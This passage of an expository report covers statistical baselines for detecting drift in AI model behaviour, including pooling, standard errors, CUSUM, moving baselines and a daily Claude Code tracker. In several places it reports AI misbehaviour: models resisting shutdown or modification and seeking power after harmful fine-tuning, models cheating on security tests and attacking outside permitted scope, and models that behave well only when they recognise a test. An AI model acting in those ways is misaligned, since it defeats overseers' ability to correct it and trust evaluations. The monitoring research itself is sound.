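*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It pools subdomains within each domain, so that estimates for subdomains with few observations also use data from the others, but it keeps the domains separate. For failure counts, this type of model gives the class's record a weight of *B* = *n* / (*n* + ν), where *n* is the number of runs in the class and ν is the number of runs at which that record and the average count equally.

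Suppose the average failure rate is 0.5% and ν is 200. A class with one failure in 50 runs has a raw rate of 2%, but *B* is only 50/250 = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is 0.8%. A class with 200 failures in 10,000 runs has the same raw rate, but *B* is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.97%.

Pooling doesn't help every class. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that replacing a class's own estimate entirely with the average reduces expected squared error exactly when the squared distance between the class's true rate and the average is smaller than the variance of its own estimate. Suppose a class's true failure rate is 2%, which is 1.5 percentage points above the average. With 50 runs, its own estimate has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so even the plain average would be a better guess. With 10,000 runs, the standard deviation is 0.14 points, and the average would be far worse.

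A smaller expected error may not be enough for safety. The pooled estimate for the 50-run class would typically be about 0.8%, less than half its true rate, and partial pooling tends to understate the rate in the most dangerous classes. Pooling different kinds of misbehaviour is even riskier. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found clear shifts in two of seven dimensions of alignment but no change in the overall score. An evaluator can pool to get a steadier estimate and still investigate each severe failure individually.

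The same approach can help the evaluator decide which features to split on. *DEPART* (2026) uses accuracy scores from many models, benchmarks and languages to estimate how much of the variation between languages comes from the language itself, how much from its combination with a particular model, and how much from its combination with a particular benchmark. It can do this even though many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial. If a feature accounted for almost none of the variation in a log of agent runs, the groups it separates would be good candidates for merging.

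Cheng, a law professor, instead proposed treating the choice of class as a *model selection* problem. Statisticians face a similar choice when they fit a curve to scattered points. A curve that bends to reach every point is *overfitted*, because it follows random noise and predicts new points badly, while a straight line may be *underfitted*, meaning that it misses a real bend. Cheng argues that overly narrow classes are overfitted models and overly broad ones are underfitted, so the formulas statisticians use to choose between curves can also be used to choose between classes.

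One such formula is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of failure rates in the model and *L* is the probability of the observed results at the best-fitting rates. Lower is better, so each extra rate must improve the fit enough to offset its penalty of 2. For the baseline in the table, a single failure rate gives an AIC of 398.8. Separate rates for easy and hard tasks give 342.4, so the split is well worth making. If the evaluator instead splits the runs by odd and even dates and finds 14 failures in one half and 15 in the other, the AIC rises to 400.8, and the broad class is better.

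Franklin considers this workable but thinks it is simpler to find the features that correlate with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. He also notes that AIC is only one respectable option and arguably lacks a firm theoretical basis. Neither method helps when the ideal class is empty and the wider classes conflict.

AIC has two further problems when applied to model runs. Its penalty covers the number of rates in a model but not the number of splits the evaluator tried. An irrelevant split in two beats the single class by chance about 16% of the time, so an evaluator who tried a hundred such splits would accept about sixteen. A split also scores well on AIC if it predicts failure, whatever the cause. For example, separating runs of more than fifty steps from those of fewer predicts failure well but can conceal a deterioration.

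Cheng limits the claim to the courtroom. Nobody knows how to find the single best class, but a court only has to decide which of the two sides' proposals is better. A developer that tests its own model usually has no opponent to propose a rival baseline. An outside auditor could propose one, and AIC could then be used to compare the two.

### A model's own past or its peers

Laboratory medicine has faced a similar choice for decades. Most blood tests come with a *reference interval*, the range that covers the middle 95% of results from healthy people. Laboratories usually estimate it from single samples from at least 120 people (Coskun, 2024, *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data*). But each person's results fluctuate around their own set point, often within a much narrower range, so a result inside the reference interval can still be unusual for that person.

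The *index of individuality*, which Eugene Harris introduced in 1974, compares these two kinds of variation:

index = √(CV_A² + CV_I²) / CV_G.

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. CV_A is the variation from the measurement itself, CV_I the variation within one person, and CV_G the variation between people's set points. *The Generation and Applications of Biological Variation Data in Laboratory Medicine* (Vasani, Patel and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual interpretation, that the population interval is of little use for detecting a change in one person when the ratio is below 0.6 and much more useful when it is above 1.4. Most substances fall below 0.6.

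*A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both cases. For creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, CV_A is 3.0, CV_I is 4.4 and CV_G is 16.0, which gives an index of 0.33. For the hormone 11-deoxycortisol, the figures are 5.3, 50.0 and 33.5, which give an index of 1.50. Readers need to check whether a source inverts the formula, because *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* describes a veterinary convention that does, so that a high number means high individuality.

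*The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999) found that, for a change of a given absolute size, the index does not affect how many people a single test classifies as abnormal. The index matters when a doctor repeats the test. If it is very low, the second result will be close to the first and add nothing, because a healthy person with an unusual set point will be unusual again. Similarly, an evaluator who reruns a model that differs from its peers may only confirm that it differs, without learning whether it has changed.

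To judge a change between two results from the same person, laboratories use the *reference change value*:

RCV = √2 × *Z* × √(CV_A² + CV_I²).

*Z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and the √2 accounts for noise in both results. Vasani and colleagues describe a 42-year-old man whose creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.2 mg/dL in a day, an increase of 33%. Their figures for the variation give an RCV of 17.2%, so the change is significant. But both results fall within the population interval implied by Røys and colleagues' figures, roughly 0.54 to 1.26 mg/dL, so a doctor who looked only at that interval would have seen nothing unusual.

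The RCV has a weakness of its own. An extreme result is partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the population average even if nothing has changed. Røys and colleagues correct for this *regression to the mean* with the shrinkage formula from the previous section, where *n* is now the number of earlier results from one patient. The patient's expected value lies between their own average and the population's, and the method flags a new result if it is more than

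*Z* × √(1 − *B*₁*B*ₙ) × σ_pop

away from that value. Here σ_pop is the standard deviation in the population, and *B*₁ and *B*ₙ are the shrinkage weights after one and *n* earlier results. With no earlier results, *B*ₙ is 0 and the formula gives the ordinary population interval. For creatinine, where *B*₁ is 0.92, a single earlier result narrows the interval to 39% of its original width, and five narrow it to 31%. No amount of further history would bring it below 28%.

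Røys and colleagues tested the method on 30 healthy volunteers who gave weekly samples for ten weeks. A well-calibrated interval should flag about 5% of their results. With settings from routine hospital data, the personal intervals flagged 3.7% of phosphate results, while the population interval flagged 5.4%. With the same settings, the personal intervals for albumin flagged only 0.3% of results, which suggests that they were too wide. With settings from the volunteers' own data, the personal intervals flagged 16.4% of cortisol results, probably because the method assumes that everyone fluctuates equally and cortisol varies much more in some people than in others. All the volunteers were healthy, so the study measured false alarms but not how many illnesses the intervals would detect. Røys and colleagues also warn that a sample taken during illness can distort a personal baseline.

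None of these studies involved AI models, but the comparison of variation within and between individuals applies to them too. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, three OpenAI models cheated at rates so similar that chance could explain the differences, so their average would be a reasonable baseline for cheating by another OpenAI model. The rates differed far more in AISI's test of attacks outside the permitted scope. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 6.3% to 20%, it would still be well below GPT-6 Astra's, and the change would be apparent only in comparison with Sol's own earlier runs. Three models are too few to calculate a trustworthy index, but enough to show that the right baseline can differ between behaviours.

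Peers are more useful for detecting a model that has always been bad, unless they all share its fault. Medicine uses such comparisons too, but sets many diagnostic thresholds separately, from patients' data. Coskun's example is diabetes, which doctors diagnose at a fasting glucose level of 126 mg/dL or above, rather than at the upper limit of the healthy range.

For a newly released model, an evaluator using the shrinkage formula would start with the record of similar models and give more weight to the model's own runs as they accumulate. That only makes sense while those runs all come from the same model. If the provider replaces the model without changing its name, the evaluator will be mixing runs from two different models.

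## How much data does a baseline need?

A baseline failure rate is an estimate, just as a recent one is. If an agent failed 4 of its first 100 runs, its true failure rate could easily be 2% or 8%, and an evaluator who treats the 4% as exact may report changes that never happened. The baseline needs enough runs to make the uncertainty in its failure rate smaller than the change the evaluator wants to detect.

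### The error in a difference

Each run either fails or does not. If a failure has probability *p*, and the evaluator scores a failure as 1 and anything else as 0, a single result has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The failure rate over *n* independent runs is the average of *n* such results, and averaging divides the variance by *n*. When the evaluator subtracts the baseline rate from the recent rate, chance errors in both affect the answer, so the two variances add. The square root of the sum is the *standard error* of the difference, which measures how widely the difference would scatter if nothing had changed:

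standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*_recent + 1/*n*_baseline)].

Here *p* is the failure rate of the two windows combined. With enough runs, an unchanged model produces a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Anthropic encourages researchers to report a standard error with every evaluation score and to use it when comparing two models.

Collecting more recent runs shrinks 1/*n*_recent but not 1/*n*_baseline. Suppose an agent fails about 10% of the time and the baseline has 400 runs. Even with unlimited recent runs, the standard error would still be √(0.09/400), or 1.5 percentage points, so a change of less than about 3 points couldn't be distinguished from chance. In the twelve-month example, December is 2.9 standard errors above January to November by this formula, instead of 3.1, which puts it just inside the limit.

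A change of exactly 1.96 standard errors is also too small to detect reliably, because chance will push the measured difference below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors. If both windows have the same number of runs, each needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (2.8/*d*)²,

where *d* is the change to be detected. Halving *d* quadruples the number of runs.

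### A daily test of Claude Code

MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model developers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab built this tracker in response to Anthropic's account of the 2025 faults. In late January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4 percentage points over the previous month. A Hacker News discussion of the result, copied on Frontpage, raised most of the problems such a baseline can have.

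The tracker reports the share of tasks passed, but the formula is the same for passes and failures. Suppose the pass rate fell from 58% to 54%. A single day's 50 runs have a 95% margin of about 14 points, so a day at 45% would still count as normal. One commenter called the daily figure meaningless for this reason. Thirty days provide 1,500 runs, and the verdict then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Standard error of the difference | Size of a 4-point drop | Chance of a difference this large if nothing changed |
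|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as exact | 1.3 points | 3.1 standard errors | 0.2% |
| 1,500 runs | 1.8 points | 2.2 standard errors | 3% |
| 500 runs | 2.6 points | 1.6 standard errors | 12% |

Another commenter on Frontpage suspected that MarginLab was treating the baseline as exact, because it seemed to draw an interval around one value and check whether the other fell outside it. Thresholds for a later model support the suspicion. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives a daily threshold of ±13.8 points (50 runs), a weekly one of ±4.8 (350 runs) and a monthly one of ±2.3 (1,400 runs). The daily threshold implies a pass rate near one half. At that rate, the formula gives ±5.2 for a week and ±2.6 for a month if the baseline is known exactly, and ±3.7 for a month if the baseline also comes from 1,400 runs. The published monthly threshold therefore seems to include no allowance for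 error in the baseline.

Commenters also asked where the baseline came from. One noticed that the graph began on 8 January and wondered whether the pass rate had been unusually high that day. If MarginLab had no earlier data, it had about 1,100 runs by 29 January to supply both the baseline and the comparison window. A 4-point drop between two windows of 550 runs each would be only 1.3 standard errors.

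Even a real drop would not have shown that the model itself had become worse. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so the *harness* (the software that gives the model its instructions and runs its tools) can change during either window. In the Hacker News discussion, a member of the Claude Code team said that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. That fault can hardly explain the whole drop, because three bad days out of thirty would lower the monthly average by 4 points only if the pass rate on those days fell by 40 points.

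MarginLab would need about 2,400 runs in each window to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point drop, which means 48 days of daily tests before the change and 48 after it. An evaluator who can't wait that long must run more tests per day or accept that they will miss smaller drops.

### Repeating the same tasks

A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, advised running 300 tasks instead of 50 and repeating the set five or ten times a day. More tasks and more repetitions reduce different kinds of uncertainty.

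If both windows use the same tasks, the evaluator can compare each task with itself, which statisticians call *paired analysis*. Differences in difficulty then cancel out. Write *p*ᵢ for the pass rate on task *i*. The chance variation in a run on that task is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and across an evenly repeated set the average is

average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) = *p*(1 − *p*) − variance of the *p*ᵢ.

The more the tasks differ in difficulty, the more the ordinary formula overstates the noise. Suppose the agent passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 26% of the time, for an average of 58%. The average variance per run is then 0.141, rather than the 0.244 the ordinary formula gives. With 1,500 runs in each window, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.8 points to 1.4, and a 4-point drop rises from 2.2 standard errors to 2.9. So the tracker's evidence may be stronger than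 the table suggests, if it repeated the same tasks in both periods.

However, that conclusion applies only to those 50 tasks. An update may help with some tasks and hurt with others, so the average change depends partly on which tasks the evaluator picked. If the changes differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the choice of 50 tasks adds an error of 20/√50, or 2.8 points, to any claim about programming in general. Using 300 tasks would reduce this error to 1.2 points, but repeating the same 50 for a year would not reduce it.

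### When failures are rare

Many of the failures that matter most for safety almost never occur in testing. If a baseline contains no failures and the evaluator takes its rate of zero as exact, a single later failure looks impossible. But a model with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* independent runs without failing. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

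upper bound = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, the next 1,000 runs would contain at least one failure 63% of the time.

Suppose a baseline of 3,000 runs contains no failures and the next 1,000 runs contain three. If nothing has changed, each failure was equally likely to occur anywhere in the 4,000 runs, so it had a one-in-four chance of being in the last 1,000. The chance that all three would be there is (1/4)³, or 1.6%. With two failures, the chance is 6%, which many evaluators would consider too high to report a change. The table shows the same probability for other failure-free baselines, each followed by 1,000 recent runs.

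| Baseline runs without a failure | All of 1 failure in recent runs | All of 2 failures | All of 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3,000 | 25% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

A long clean record is therefore useful, because even one or two failures after it can count as evidence. These probabilities apply to a single planned comparison, and repeated checks produce more coincidences. They also concern only whether the failure rate has risen, so a severe failure still deserves its own investigation.

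Rates slightly above zero are also hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. With 500 replies from each, the expected counts are 2 and 4.5, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

### Runs that fail together

All these calculations assume that the results of different runs are independent. Real runs often share a user, server, codebase or question, and those that do tend to succeed or fail together, as the misrouted requests of August 2025 did.

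If the runs come in groups of *m* and the correlation between two runs in a group is ρ, then *n* runs contain only as much information as

*n*_effective = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose an agent makes ten runs for each of 100 customers and ρ is 0.2. The denominator is 2.8, so the 1,000 runs are worth about 357. More runs for the same customers help less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 100/0.2, or 500. The evaluator needs more customers.

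Kaplan found that replies to paraphrases of the same question were correlated, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance triples, separating 0.4% from 0.9% takes 12,000 replies instead of 4,000. Kaplan also criticises a well-known evaluation of emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training) for using eight questions. The evaluation has only eight independent units, however many replies the researchers collect.

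Days can form groups too. Traffic, server load and software releases may move every run on a given day in the same direction, so the daily failure rates vary more than chance predicts. Statisticians call this *overdispersion*. If σ is the standard deviation of this extra movement, the variance of the average over *D* days, with *m* runs a day, is

*p*(1 − *p*)/(*Dm*) + σ²/*D*.

The second term shrinks only when the baseline covers more days. If the pass rate is 56% and daily scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points beyond sampling noise, an evaluator who makes all 1,500 runs in one day would calculate a 95% margin of 2.5 points, but the true margin is 6.4. Spreading the same runs over thirty days gives a margin of 2.7. Following the advice to run hundreds of tasks several times a day therefore makes each day's score more precise, but a baseline taken from one such day could still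 be several points off.

Slow changes further reduce the effective amount of data, because a bad day will probably be followed by another (*autocorrelation*). If the correlation between consecutive days is φ, and it is multiplied by φ for each further day of separation, a long run of *D* days is worth approximately *D*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent days. With φ at 0.5, thirty days are worth about ten independent ones.

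The evaluator could measure the scatter of past daily rates instead of guessing σ, but that also needs a long record. With 20 independent, normally distributed daily results, the estimated standard deviation is typically about 16% too high or too low. If it is 16% too low, control limits set at three standard deviations give a false alarm about once in 84 checks instead of once in 370. If it is 16% too high, false alarms drop to about once in 2,000 checks, but real changes take longer to detect. With 100 days of results, the typical range narrows to between once in 190 checks and once in 760. Errors in the estimated average widen both ranges. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same procedure on the same stable model and get very different alarm rates because they started in different months.

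### How much unchanged models vary

The extra variation has to be measured because it can't be predicted from a model's settings. Answers can vary even when the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, is set to zero, though many developers expect them to be identical. For *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model that always repeated the same answer would score 3% to 5%, because that answer still counts as one distinct answer. So Llama typically gave two or three versions of an answer, and GPT-4o-mini gave five to seven. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms raised the figures to 57% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Llama. At temperature 0.7, almost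 every run gave a different answer.

These 2025 results concern wording, so they can't be used to estimate noise in a failure rate. Two correct answers may be worded differently, and a single-character difference between two programs may make one of them crash. To estimate that noise, the evaluator needs repeat runs scored the same way as the real comparison.

An agent's results also vary with the computer it works on. Anthropic points out that agents with different computing resources and time limits are not taking the same test. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents working on the command line, recommends a processor and memory allowance for each task, but evaluators may enforce it differently, and Anthropic found that the method of enforcement can change what the test measures.

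Whether such variation is noise depends on what the evaluator wants to measure, as with Claude Code's reasoning setting. The SWE-bench co-author listed overloaded servers among the random influences on MarginLab's scores, and another commenter replied that a tracker of the service customers receive ought to measure exactly that. An evaluator interested in customers' results should keep scores from overloaded periods in the data and sample enough days to learn how often overload happens.

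### Testing the measurement itself

Kaplan applied these ideas to changes in a model's *disposition*, its stable tendency to behave in certain ways. The study used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Thirty questions tested whether a model would decline resources or powers that its task did not require, and thirty tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions came in six paraphrases. Another 35 were harmful requests. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies as aligned or not.

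For the null test, every version of each model answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, even though nothing had changed. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance, so the intervals described this kind of noise accurately. But the test did not cover variation between server instances, where readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points. An evaluator who runs a null test on one server in one afternoon will underestimate how much results can differ between months.

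Most of the noise came from the models being tested. The classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored replies, and contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons. Adding questions would have improved the precision, whereas a better classifier would hardly have helped.

The medical fine-tuning mentioned earlier let Kaplan make changes of known size. Each model was trained on 6,000 questions with answers, and the share of harmful answers ranged from none to all. The baseline was the same model trained only on correct answers. This choice mattered because even correct medical advice weakened the models' refusals. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after that training. If the original model had been the baseline, this effect of fine-tuning itself would have been attributed to the harmful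 answers.

The table shows how much the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions changed from that baseline, in percentage points. Kaplan did not train Llama on the two lowest shares.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
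| Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and of 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. It was more precise with reasoning on because Qwen then gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), is small near 0% and 100%. But the harmful training also had the least visible effect with reasoning on. At a harmful share of 75%, Kaplan could say with some confidence that Qwen's answers had moved by less than 3 points with reasoning on, although they had moved by 30 points with reasoning off, so more data with reasoning on would not have revealed the larger change.

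In a separate experiment at the 75% share, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens (word fragments) hid most of the drop, reducing it from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to reduce the drop somewhat, but Kaplan treats that result as uncertain. The reasoning was aligned about as often as the answers, so the model did not seem to be reaching selfish conclusions and then concealing them. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, and that deliberation may also restore some of its original safety training.

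Measurements of the models' internal activity supported the view that the change was present all along. When 75% of the answers were harmful, Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did when all of them were. But these readings need as carefully chosen a baseline as behavioural measurements do, because training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift from harmful content, without making the model's answers less aligned.

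Kaplan tested only two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with one training run for each harmful share, and did not test provider updates. The questions looked like test questions, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass them. In the main experiments, when Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked the question again. This probably hid part of the change, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it. An evaluator who drops unfinished runs from both windows may likewise lose the runs in which the model has changed most.

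## Should the baseline stay fixed or move with time?

Even a baseline with plenty of data goes out of date, because users bring new kinds of task and developers change the software around the model. An evaluator can keep the old records as the standard, which is a *fixed baseline*, or use a *moving baseline*, which always covers the most recent period, such as the latest four weeks.

A fixed baseline suits anyone who needs to know whether the tests run at release still describe the model. The baseline doesn't move as the model gets worse, so small changes add up to a larger measured difference. Results from different months also stay comparable because they all use the same baseline.

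A moving baseline suits an engineer who wants to know whether something broke this week. Suppose the operator starts selling the agent to law firms, whose tasks are harder, and the failure rate doubles for that reason alone. A fixed baseline could then produce a signal almost every week, and engineers would soon ignore these signals, including one caused by a new fault. A moving baseline adjusts to the new customers within a few weeks, so signals become rare again and indicate a recent change. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, recommends fixed baselines from before deployment for most purposes and rolling ones for seasonal or evolving data.

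### A slow rise

Suppose the number of failures rises by *r* a week, and the moving baseline covers *W* weeks, with a gap of *g* weeks before the week under judgement. The baseline weeks then lie between *g* + 1 and *g* + *W* weeks in the past. Their average age is *g* + (*W* + 1)/2 weeks, so the baseline lags behind the current count by

lag = *r* × (*g* + (*W* + 1)/2).

The lag doesn't depend on how long the rise has lasted, but the difference from a fixed baseline keeps growing and is *r* × *t* after *t* weeks.

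An evaluator can also use an *exponentially weighted average*, which never drops old data completely but gives it less and less weight. Each week, the baseline moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest count. In a long steady rise, the baseline ends up rising by *r* a week as well. Since each weekly step is λ times the lag, the lag must be

lag = *r*/λ.

With λ at 0.4, this gives 2.5*r*, the same as a four-week moving baseline with no gap.

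A moving baseline can miss slow change because it moves with the change. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a week and has been failing 20 times a week, and the count then starts to rise by one a week. With a fixed baseline of 20, the three-standard-deviation limit is 20 + 3√20 = 33.4, and the expected count passes it in week 14. With a baseline averaged over the previous four weeks, the expected count rises to 2.5 failures above the baseline and stays there. That gap is about half a standard deviation at the start and less later on, because the noise grows with the count. After a year the agent fails 72 times a week, 3.6 times as often as before, but each week still looks much like the four before it.

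A long gap helps only for a while. With a gap of 13 weeks, the lag of the four-week baseline grows to 15.5 failures, and the expected count again passes the limit in week 14. But the limit rises with the baseline, and from week 23 the expected count is back below the limit. Signals would then become less frequent while the agent kept getting worse, and someone who looked only at the signals might think the problem had gone away.

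### A sudden step

A moving baseline does better with a large, sudden change. If the agent's failures jump from 20 to 40 a week, the first bad week is about 4.5 standard deviations above the old level, and either kind of baseline will probably detect it. After four weeks, the moving baseline has risen to 40, so there will probably be no more signals, even if nobody acted on the early ones.

Smaller steps are a bigger problem. The table shows what happens if failures jump from 20 to 30 a week and stay there. The chances are approximate because the table treats each baseline as equal to its expected value.

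| Week after the step | Moving baseline | Its upper limit | Chance of a signal, moving | Chance of a signal, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 33.4 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 36.7 | 12% | 26% |
| 3 | 25 | 40.0 | 3% | 26% |
| 4 | 27.5 | 43.2 | 1% | 26% |
| 5 | 30 | 46.4 | 0.2% | 26% |

With the fixed baseline, the chance of a signal is the same every week, so the probability of at least one signal is 69% after four weeks and 95% after ten. With the moving baseline, that probability is only about 37% after four weeks and hardly grows after that. An evaluator who uses a moving baseline will therefore probably never notice a moderate step unless they notice it in the first few weeks.

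### Comparing methods fairly

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms, so statisticians set the methods to the same average run length before comparing their delays.

For the agent that normally fails 20 times a week, chance pushes the count above the limit of 33.4 about once in 370 weeks, or seven years. If the true level rises to 30, the average wait for a signal is about four weeks. If it rises only to 25, the wait is about twenty weeks, because the check uses only one week's count at a time and a count of 26 or 27 never exceeds the limit.

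The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, remembers those small excesses. If *x* is this week's count and μ the baseline level, the evaluator updates a running total *S* each week:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *x* − μ − *k*).

The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from building up in the total *S*, and evaluators usually set *k* to half the change they want to detect. *S* can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't offset later bad ones. The method signals a change when *S* passes a threshold *h*.

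With μ at 20 and *k* at 2.5, counts of 26, 24, 27, 25, 28 and 26 add 3.5, 1.5, 4.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 3.5, for a total of 21, though none of the counts is close to the single-week limit of 33.4. A threshold of about 18 gives roughly one false alarm in 370 weeks, as before, but the average delay in detecting a rise to 25 falls from about twenty weeks to seven or eight. If every count in the slow rise above equals its expected value, the total passes 18 in week 9, five weeks before a count passes the single-week limit.

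CUSUM is slower than the single-week limit to detect large jumps. If failures rise from 20 to 40, the single-week limit has about an 85% chance of detecting the jump in the first week, while CUSUM has about a 50% chance. An evaluator can run both, but this produces more false alarms.

CUSUM also needs a fixed baseline. If μ were a four-week moving average, each week of the slow rise would exceed it by 2.5 failures on average. The allowance would cancel that excess exactly, so the total would grow only by chance.

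### Checking every week

A method with an average run length of 370 weeks will eventually give a false alarm, and has a 13% chance of doing so within a year. *Anytime-valid* methods instead limit the chance of ever giving one, however often the evaluator checks. They do this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value at once.

glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistical software library, demonstrates one on a simulated customer-service assistant. Each week, an AI grader checks 100 conversations for hallucinations (made-up statements), and people review 20 of them. The operator wants to know if the hallucination rate rises above 30%.

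In one simulation, the true rate stayed at 28% for fifty weeks. Computing a new confidence interval every week gave four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In another simulation, the rate started rising after week 15 and reached 63% in week 45. The weekly intervals gave their first alarm in week 10, before the rise began, and the monitor gave its first in week 38.

The signal came late, since the true rate had passed 30% in week 18 and was about 55% by week 38. This was partly because the monitor tracks the average rate over all weeks since the start, so fifteen good weeks kept pulling it down. Even in week 50 this average was only 43.7%. The monitor also used a confidence level of 70%, which allows up to a 30% chance of a false alarm over the whole period. A stricter level would have delayed the signal further. Each scenario was a single simulation, so the results illustrate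 the trade-off but don't measure it.

### Disease surveillance

Health agencies have to detect outbreaks within days or weeks, and many of their methods use moving baselines. CDC's Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), introduced in the first section, compares each day's count *Y* with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of seven recent days. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas for its three main versions:

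- C1 = (*Y* − μ)/σ, with μ and σ from the seven days just before;
- C2 = (*Y* − μ)/σ, with μ and σ from the seven days that ended three days ago;
- C3 = the sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over the latest three days.

C1 and C2 signal above 3, and C3 signals above 2. The "C" stands for CUSUM, but C1 and C2 test each day separately, like a Shewhart chart. Only C3 combines results across days. If C2 is 2 on three consecutive days, C3 reaches 3 and signals, although C2 did not signal on any of those days.

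By the lag formula, C1's baseline is on average four days old. The two-day gap, which *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* calls a guard band, raises the average age of C2's baseline to six days. In a steady rise, the difference between the current value and the baseline is therefore 50% larger for C2 than for C1.

Seven days are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If daily counts are independent and normally distributed, a count is more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 days when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. C1 estimates both from seven days, so it gives a false alarm about once in 65 days. With 28 days, it would give one about once in 300 days.

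However, when New York City's health department tested C2 with baselines of 14 and 28 days, the longer baselines made little difference, and the department kept the seven-day version, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. But that test measured the average size of the prediction error, which can stay almost the same while false alarms become much rarer. The department also raised the method's minimum standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0, which prevents alarms when seven quiet days are nearly identical.

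An advantage of short baselines is that they keep up with seasonal changes. *FluBreaks*, which looked for flu epidemics in Google search data, used baselines of four and eight weeks. By the lag formula, with no gap, these lag the season by 2.5 and 4.5 weeks, so the shorter one is less likely to cause a false alarm when flu searches rise normally before winter. Use of an AI product could also be seasonal, for example if its users are mainly students in term time.

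When historical records contain few confirmed outbreaks, researchers can add artificial ones. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* inserted a simulated epidemic into real clinic data at 52 different points in a year and measured the average delay before the first true alarm. It also counted false alarms in the same data without the epidemic, along with the patients involved, since someone would have to investigate those cases. It repeated the comparison of delay and false alarms over a range of thresholds. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* found, using synthetic data, that C3 was the best of the three EARS methods, though such rankings can depend on the kind of outbreak simulated. An AI evaluator could similarly add known failures to old logs and measure how soon each baseline reveals them.

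### Five years of history

EARS is useful where little past data exists. When several years of data are available, health agencies can use the *Farrington algorithm*, which predicts this week's count from that record. According to *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, Farrington and colleagues introduced it in 1996 for weekly disease reports, and its model allows for a trend and for more variation than chance would produce.

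The UK Health Security Agency uses a later version. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* explains that it fits the previous five years of weekly counts with

log(expected count) = constant + β × week + seasonal term.

If *U* is the 99.5th percentile of the counts the model considers possible this week, the algorithm calculates

exceedance = (observed − expected) / (*U* − expected)

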